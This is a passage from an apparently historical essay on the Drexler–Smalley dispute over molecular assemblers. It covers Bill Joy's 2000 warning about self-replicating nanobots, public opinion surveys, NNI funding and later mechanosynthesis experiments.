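Drexler's main reply was that nobody had proposed the machine Smalley refuted. In the open letter that began their December 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, he wrote that an assembler would position reactive molecules, not loose atoms. The atoms in such a molecule are already bonded and hold each other in place, so the assembler doesn't need a finger for each one. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without any fingers. Drexler's 1986 design supports his reply, since its arm carries small groups of atoms on the tip of a molecular tool. He has since conceded, in *When Ideas Round to False*, that robots stacking single atoms would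 be chemically absurd and that chemists were right to reject them.

Smalley replied to Drexler, in a magazine read by chemists, that larger building blocks only made the problem worse because there were more atoms to control. An assembler that used something like enzymes could do precise chemistry, he argued, but only in water, so it could not make anything that is unstable in water. He noted that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium, and asked how such a nanobot would build a radio or a laser. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

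This is a serious objection to Drexler's promises, but it does much less to dispel Joy's fear. A replicator could consume a forest even if it couldn't build a laser. Bacteria are confined to water chemistry and the materials of life, and they still spread. Smalley said a water-based nanobot would have many vulnerabilities and limitations, but he didn't say which of them would stop it from spreading.

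Drexler replied that he had mentioned enzymes only as a comparison. His factories would contain no enzymes and no roaming nanobots. They would work dry, with conveyors and positioning devices that kept molecules apart until they were meant to meet. If some conditions yielded the wrong product, the designer would choose other conditions or another product. In his last letter, Smalley conceded more than he had before. He agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions could be anything but "a very, very short list". Neither of Smalley's letters names Joy, but Baum's introduction cites Joy as an example of how darker ideas about nanotechnology had reached the public.

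In 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported tests of whether pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. Its many co-authors include Freitas and Merkle. The researchers stand tool molecules upright on a surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, and lower a flat silicon chip onto one of them, in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip away, the tool either leaves its carbon behind or tears out a silicon atom. On bare silicon, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, got the carbon to stay in 107 of 197 attempts, which is close to what Smalley predicted. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, and it succeeded in all 163 attempts. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated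 Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, coated the silicon with hydrogen, leaving bare only the sites where they wanted carbon, and placed the carbon correctly in 184 of 197 attempts. They also laid down nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X.

Drexler's remedy of changing the conditions works for a few reactions, without water or enzymes, and the fingers are neither too fat nor too sticky. But Smalley's list of workable reactions is still short. The longest sequence for which Cowie and colleagues give success rates has four steps and places eight carbon atoms, with yields of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Each tool molecule delivers one load before the researchers move to a fresh one, and a laboratory microscope does the positioning. Drexler's replicator would have to place up to a billion atoms and make its own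 tools, and nothing in these experiments copies itself.

### What the fear might cost

The nanoscientists also argued that the fear did harm whether or not it was justified. At the September 2000 workshop, Service reported, Richard Klausner, the head of the National Cancer Institute, said public acceptance could be the field's biggest problem. He was concerned that patients might refuse an implanted sensor that watches for cancer if they had never heard of such a thing; he was not worried about nanobots. He wanted outsiders to help plan the research, as AIDS activists had done for AIDS drugs. Other participants asked whether cheaper laboratory tools would make it easier for terrorists or small groups to engineer dangerous microbes. They considered this a very real concern, and it is also the genetic part of Joy's argument.

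By 2004 the worry about public opinion had grown stronger. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology’s Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004) quotes Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard calling a public turned against nanotechnology "the biggest danger we face in this field". He also said that no one with half a brain took gray goo seriously. Vicki Colvin, who directed a centre at Smalley's university, said the genetically modified crop industry had got into trouble because it belittled people's concerns, a lesson that fits poorly with Williams's remark about gray goo.

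Smalley's evidence that the fear was reaching the young came from Houston. A few weeks before his last letter to Drexler, he gave a talk called "Be a Scientist, Save the World" to some 700 middle and high school pupils in the Spring Branch district. Hundreds of them had written essays beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and Smalley read the top thirty. He told Drexler that nearly half of the thirty writers assumed nanobots could copy themselves, and that most were deeply worried about a future in which nanobots spread around the world. He wrote that Drexler and people around him had "scared our children".

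Nearly half of thirty is about fourteen essays. They show that the idea had reached schoolchildren in one district by late 2003, and that some able students took it for fact. Their worry is more striking because the essay title invited enthusiasm. But somebody had chosen these thirty from hundreds, perhaps favouring the most dramatic, and all the writers had been willing to call themselves nanogeeks, so we can't infer from the essays what share of Houston's children were afraid, let alone of America's. Nor can we tell whether the fear was growing, because we have no essays from before April 2000 to compare. Smalley does not say where the students had met the idea. He blamed Drexler's circle, but the source could also have been Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanobots, which had come out the year before. And if fear drives young people away from science, those it drove away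 are unlikely to have entered a competition for nanogeeks.

In the open letter, Drexler wrote that Smalley "apparently" feared that warnings about long-term dangers would cost current research its funding. Smalley had all but confirmed this by saying in the same statement that the nightmare should not scare people away and that the NNI should go forward. He also had a business interest. Houston Press reported in 2005 that he had founded a company in 2000 to manufacture carbon nanotubes, and that he was pressing for a Texas petrol tax to pay for research. These possible motives have no bearing on whether the chemistry was right, and he had criticised assemblers before the NNI or the company existed. If he did fear for the funding, he turned out to be wrong, since the NNI's budget for 2004 was $961 million, about twice what Clinton had requested for its first year.

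Drexler added that his warnings had always been an argument for more research, because the United States and its allies needed to reach the technology first. He wrote that trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility would fail and expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash". That prediction remains untested because no one has built an assembler. By 2004 Drexler, like Smalley, had a complaint about the young. He told Physics Today that a generation of researchers was learning that molecular manufacturing would threaten their careers.

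The physicist Richard Jones doubts that such pressure explains why Drexler's programme "remains largely unrealised". In *The slow road to digital matter* (2025), he points out that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a scientific career, and that an American quarrel did not bind anyone in China. He puts more weight on the practical difficulties and the possibility that Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology. The Canadian government and a company that prints banknotes paid for the Ottawa experiments, which fits Jones's point about American quarrels. The fact that the NNI did not pay for them also gives Drexler's complaint some support.

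## How far the essay caused the alarm and Smalley's critique

Smalley had formed his objections to the assembler more than two years before Joy's essay. In November 1997 he gave the keynote talk at a Foresight conference in Palo Alto, which drew 325 enthusiasts, and later told the Los Angeles Times that fat fingers and sticky fingers were "the two problems I often talk about". He said that ten or twenty atoms near a reaction affect its outcome and that each can move in three directions, so a robot might have to control sixty movements at once. He also said that you can't get a boy and a girl to fall in love just by pushing them at each other, a comparison that later gave his *Scientific American* article its title.

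In 1997, though, Smalley thought there was a way round the problem. He said a robot's finger could not build with atoms by itself, but with a catalyst or enzyme on its tip, "then I think you can do it". This is close to the reply Drexler gave him in 2003. By then Smalley was arguing that enzymes would confine the machine to water, a limit he had not mentioned in the interview.

In the 1997 interview, Smalley's doubts were about whether assemblers could make anything anyone wanted, as Drexler's admirers hoped. He pointed out that this depended on their size. A coffee cup could hold billions of assemblers if each fitted into a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across, but a few hundred at most if each took up a cubic centimetre, and those few hundred, working one atom at a time, would need years to make anything. He expected science to end material need, but "probably not through the universal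 assembler". He called the Foresight community a fan club and added, laughing, "God love 'em". Neither he nor the interviewer brought up runaway machines.

In his paper for the September 2000 workshop, which the Foresight Institute excerpts, Smalley held the same view of chemistry but now called the machine impossible. His target had also changed, from a machine that builds things to order to one that copies itself and might get loose. In 1997 he was speaking to Drexler's admirers, whose boldness he wanted chemists to share, while in 2000 he was addressing officials and wanted them to press on with the NNI. He was still as enthusiastic about his own field, which both texts describe as "the ultimate level of finesse". He cited no experiment from the intervening years to show that the problem was impossible rather than hard, so his new certainty needs some other explanation.

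### Joy, the NNI and Smalley's "impossible"

Joy's essay is the obvious candidate, but the timing fits it only loosely. If the essay alone had provoked Smalley, he should have been at his fiercest in the spring of 2000. In August, when a radio programme gave him a national audience and a direct question about runaway robots, he called them a silly concern "at the moment". The word "impossible" came some weeks later, in a paper for the people who funded his field. (One shouldn't make too much of this, since an answer on the radio is less considered than a written paper.)

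Smalley did not name Joy in the radio answer, in the excerpted paper or in his letters to Drexler. He came closest when he wrote that "in the millennial year 2000 the principal fear" was the nanobot. Drexler's book was fourteen years old by then, so something must have revived the fear, and Joy's essay is by far the most likely cause. Smalley also let *Science* quote him in an article that was clearly about Joy.

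Others have explicitly linked Smalley's critique to Joy's essay. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* makes the strongest claim, that Smalley tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because they threatened government funding. Drexler co-founded the institute, and it suited his side to give Smalley a selfish motive. The page also quotes a milder claim by Rudy Baum, the magazine editor who introduced the 2003 letters, that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology "threatens public support for it". The historian Patrick McCray has also made the link.

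In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), two science-policy scholars at Arizona State University, suggest that scientists deemed self-replication impossible because they couldn't accept what would follow if it were possible. If nanobots could run out of control, they argue, there was a strong case for giving up some research, which scientists found unthinkable. The NNI's own brochure had promised "unprecedented control over the material world", and Joy's essay appeared only months after the programme's launch. This explanation doesn't depend on scientists' financial self-interest. Bennett and Sarewitz, one of whom attended the September 2000 workshop, admit that they are speculating.

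Their account explains why Smalley might have preferred "impossible" to "very difficult", since Joy's argument would still hold if nanobots were only very difficult to build. It cannot explain his "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections, which predate Joy's proposal. It also implies that other scientists with the same motive would have called nanobots impossible. Steven Block and George Whitesides had as much reason as Smalley to protect research, but they said only that nobody knew how to build one. Some of the difference must come from Smalley himself.

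Ridicule threatened the NNI, as did fear of nanobots. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, describes a 1996 profile in *Scientific American*, published four years before Joy's essay, that made Drexler and his followers look like comic eccentrics. He also observes that by keeping its distance from nanobots, the NNI protected itself against the charge of spending taxpayers' money on fantasies. A promoter of the programme would therefore have had reason to disown nanobots even if nobody had feared them.

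Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* is a less likely cause. It came out in November 2002, two years after Smalley had said "impossible" in *Science*, so it could have influenced only the later stage of the quarrel, perhaps including his complaint about frightened children.

The NNI and the essay make more sense as parts of one explanation than as competing ones. In June 1999, before either existed, Smalley testified to Congress alongside Merkle and apparently felt no need to repudiate him. The NNI then gave Smalley a programme to defend, and Joy's essay made nanobots look like a threat to it. Without the essay, he would have had much less reason to tell a room of officials about a nightmare, though he would probably still have said that assemblers wouldn't work, as he had for years.

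### Newspapers and opinion polls

Markoff (2000) reported on the essay in the *New York Times* on March 13, the day the magazine went on sale. He gave nanotechnology only a few lines, comparing the danger to ice-nine, the substance that freezes the oceans in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. He sought comment from people in computing, not chemists. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as technology had existed, probably because change frightens them. Danny Hillis, who had founded a supercomputer company, said that Joy was one of the very few technologists who try to look at the whole picture. Joy complained to Markoff that scientists had been largely silent about the dangers, and in 2001 he remarked that the technology industry had hardly responded to him.

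Coverage of nanotechnology grew quickly after that. Bennett and Sarewitz counted mentions of the word in the popular publications held by the Lexis-Nexis database and found 183 in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They suggest that Joy's essay was perhaps as important a stimulus as the launch of the NNI. Their count can't be used to separate the effects of the two, because both happened in the first three months of 2000. It also includes favorable reports of laboratory breakthroughs, which they say made up much of the coverage. Most of the increase came after 2000, when by their account the first flurry over Joy had passed.

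In their view, scientists' criticism then kept runaway nanobots out of most mainstream discussion of the field's effects on society. Physics Today reported in 2004 that gray goo had attracted more attention in the popular press than any other concern about nanotechnology. Both may be right if dangers of any kind were rarely discussed, because gray goo could then easily be the most popular concern and still be absent from most discussion. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, reviewed systematic studies of American and British coverage and found that it dealt mostly with technological progress and only rarely with risks.

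The best guide to what readers believed is Flagg's *Nanotechnology and the Public* (2005), since newspaper coverage does not show this. It reviewed twenty studies for a network of science museums, and the earliest was close to a poll on Joy's essay. In 2001 William Bainbridge, who co-edited the proceedings of the September 2000 workshop, asked volunteers on the internet whether they agreed with a series of statements. One was that twenty-first-century technologies, including nanotechnology, were threatening to make humans an endangered species, which is nearly the sentence that the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) quotes from the essay.

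Three later surveys used proper samples of the population. George Gaskell and colleagues asked Europeans and Americans whether nanotechnology would improve their way of life, and reported the answers in *Public Attitudes to Nanotechnology in Europe and the United States* (2004). Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University carried out the first national US survey devoted to nanotechnology, and Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein carried out another in the same year.

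| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2001 | 3,909 internet volunteers | Fewer than 1 in 10 agreed that humans were becoming an endangered species; almost 6 in 10 agreed that nanotechnology would benefit people |
| Gaskell and colleagues, 2002 | 850 Americans, about 15,000 Europeans | 50% of Americans and 29% of Europeans expected it to improve life; 35% and 53% didn't know |
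| Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004 | 1,536 Americans | Uncontrollable nano-robots came last among five risks to avoid; loss of privacy came first, with 32% |
| Scheufele and Lewenstein, 2004 | 706 Americans | 16% agreed that nanotechnology might lead to the uncontrollable spread of self-replicating robots |

Bainbridge's figure may be too low for the general public, because people who volunteered for an internet survey in 2001 were probably fonder of technology than most. The 16 per cent in the last row, about one American adult in six, is less worrying than it looks, because the statement said only that nanotechnology "may" have this result, and people readily agree that things may happen. In the same sample, 60 per cent agreed that it may lead to a loss of privacy. The robots again came last of the four risks on that list.

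Most people in Cobb and Macoubrie's survey were not worried. The Washington Times (2004) put the share at 80 per cent, while Flagg, drawing on a later paper by Cobb, gives 74 per cent. Only 8 per cent had read or talked about *Prey*, and they were no more likely than others to think the risks outweighed the benefits. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* praised the public's "remarkably accurate understanding" of the benefits and drawbacks. Seven months earlier, Smalley had accused Drexler and people around him of scaring the nation's children.

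Most people had barely heard of nanotechnology. In a 2005 survey that Flagg describes, only 42 per cent of Americans called themselves at least somewhat familiar with it, even after the interviewer had read them a definition. For genetically modified food, 66 per cent did so without hearing a definition. Besley reports that in 2009, nine years after the essay, 37 per cent of Americans in one annual survey had still heard nothing about nanotechnology.

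These polls cannot show how opinion changed in the spring of 2000, because there is no earlier survey to compare them with. They do show that if Joy's essay frightened the general public, the fear had mostly gone by 2001 or had never reached the people polled. The scientists' rebuttals cannot explain much of the calm either, because people who had never heard of nanotechnology would not have heard Smalley's argument that nanobots are impossible.

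Similarly, in interviews at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry in 2002, very few visitors mentioned fears from science fiction, and some did so only as a joke. Alpert, in *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering*, cites these interviews to argue that the scenarios of Drexler, Joy and Crichton were "simply a sideshow". She worked at a Boston museum whose nanotechnology programmes had government funding, so she had some interest in the public being relaxed about the technology, but the surveys support her. The people most worried about public alarm seem to have been the field's own scientists and backers, who had seen what happened to genetically modified crops.

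Organised opponents of nanotechnology had different main concerns from Joy's. The ETC Group, a Canadian-based campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles until there were safety standards. According to Bennett and Sarewitz, its director had already published a ten-page summary of nanotechnology in 1999. The group asked who would profit from the technology and whether the particles were toxic, and neither question depended on Joy's essay.

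### What happened to the money

In April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society while considering a bill to give federal research in the field a basis in law. Two of the four witnesses, Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, took self-replicating machines seriously. In its paper for the hearing, the committee wrote that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but that his article "did energize a debate" about rapid technological change. It credited *Prey* with bringing his concerns to a wider public. It then discussed the possible toxicity of very small particles, which it called one of the more salient concerns.

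The hearing paper also quotes a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which wrote in 2002 that speculation about nanotechnology, much of it "wildly uninformed", had captured the public's imagination and "to some extent" its fear. The surveys give this claim little support. The hearing paper is a good record of what Congress was hearing but less reliable on some facts. It dates the workshop where Smalley gave his paper to March 2001, the month the proceedings came out, but the National Nanotechnology Initiative confirms that the workshop took place in September 2000. The wrong date would put his phrase "childish fantasy" a year after Joy's essay instead of about six months.

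Whatever fear there was did not stop the NNI's budget from roughly doubling by 2004. Some members of Congress even liked the idea of self-replication. The New Atlantis, a magazine of technology and politics, quotes Representative Michael Burgess, who welcomed the bill in November 2003 as part of a move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Conceivably, Congress would have been more nervous without reassurance from Smalley and others. But Burgess, who sat on the committee that held the April hearing, was enthusiastic even though he evidently had not absorbed the message that such machines were impossible.

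Joy's essay did not lead to much funding for research on the dangers either. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the National Science Foundation committed about $10 million to research on social implications in the first four years of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). That was less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly $2.7 billion the NNI spent over the same period. Physics Today reports that the Human Genome Project set aside 3 to 5 per cent for such questions, a share that would have come to between $81 million and $135 million of the NNI's spending.

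In the first year, 2001, the foundation invited proposals on social questions but received few and funded none. The House Committee on Science quotes the Academy panel as blaming the design of the competition. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same grants, and the review committees for research centres included no social scientists.

The promise to study social effects also predates Joy's essay. The White House had announced it in January 2000, and Bennett and Sarewitz trace it to earlier programmes, including the Genome Project's. Another precedent came in 1999, when a presidential committee co-chaired by Joy recommended research on the social and economic effects of computing. He may therefore have done more for this kind of research as a government adviser than by writing the essay.

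### Who got to be a nanoscientist

The argument about nanobots had clearer consequences for Drexler's side. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, studied the American field from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, congressional hearings, news reports and 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter. In their account, futurists and novelists made the public and the government receptive to nanotechnology. Scientists then took over the word for research they were already doing and marginalized the futurists. Borrowing a popular idea also exposed the scientists to whatever else the public associated with it. This helps explain how Joy's essay about the dangers of assemblers could embarrass people who made carbon nanotubes but had benefited from Drexler's word.

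Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, look more closely at the 2003 letters and treat them as "boundary work", the sociologists' term for disputes over who belongs inside a science. They argue that the exchange helped decide whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. They hold the magazines partly responsible, because editors recruited Drexler and Smalley to represent two extremes and so turned a set of uncertainties into a two-sided dispute. On this view, the format partly explains the difference between Smalley's position in 1997, when he thought an enzyme might work, and his position in 2003. It can't explain all of the difference, because he had already written "impossible" for the workshop, where no editor had given him an opponent.

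The Foresight Institute complained that none of the two dozen presentations at the NNI's 2003 conference dealt with molecular manufacturing, and that the programme had given it no direct funding. An earlier version of the 2003 act would have ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically sound. According to The New Atlantis, the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed, as one of its officials admitted to a reporter. The final act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. It kept the request for a study of self-replicating machines and their release into nature, even though Congress had dropped the study that might have shown whether Drexler's machines could be built.
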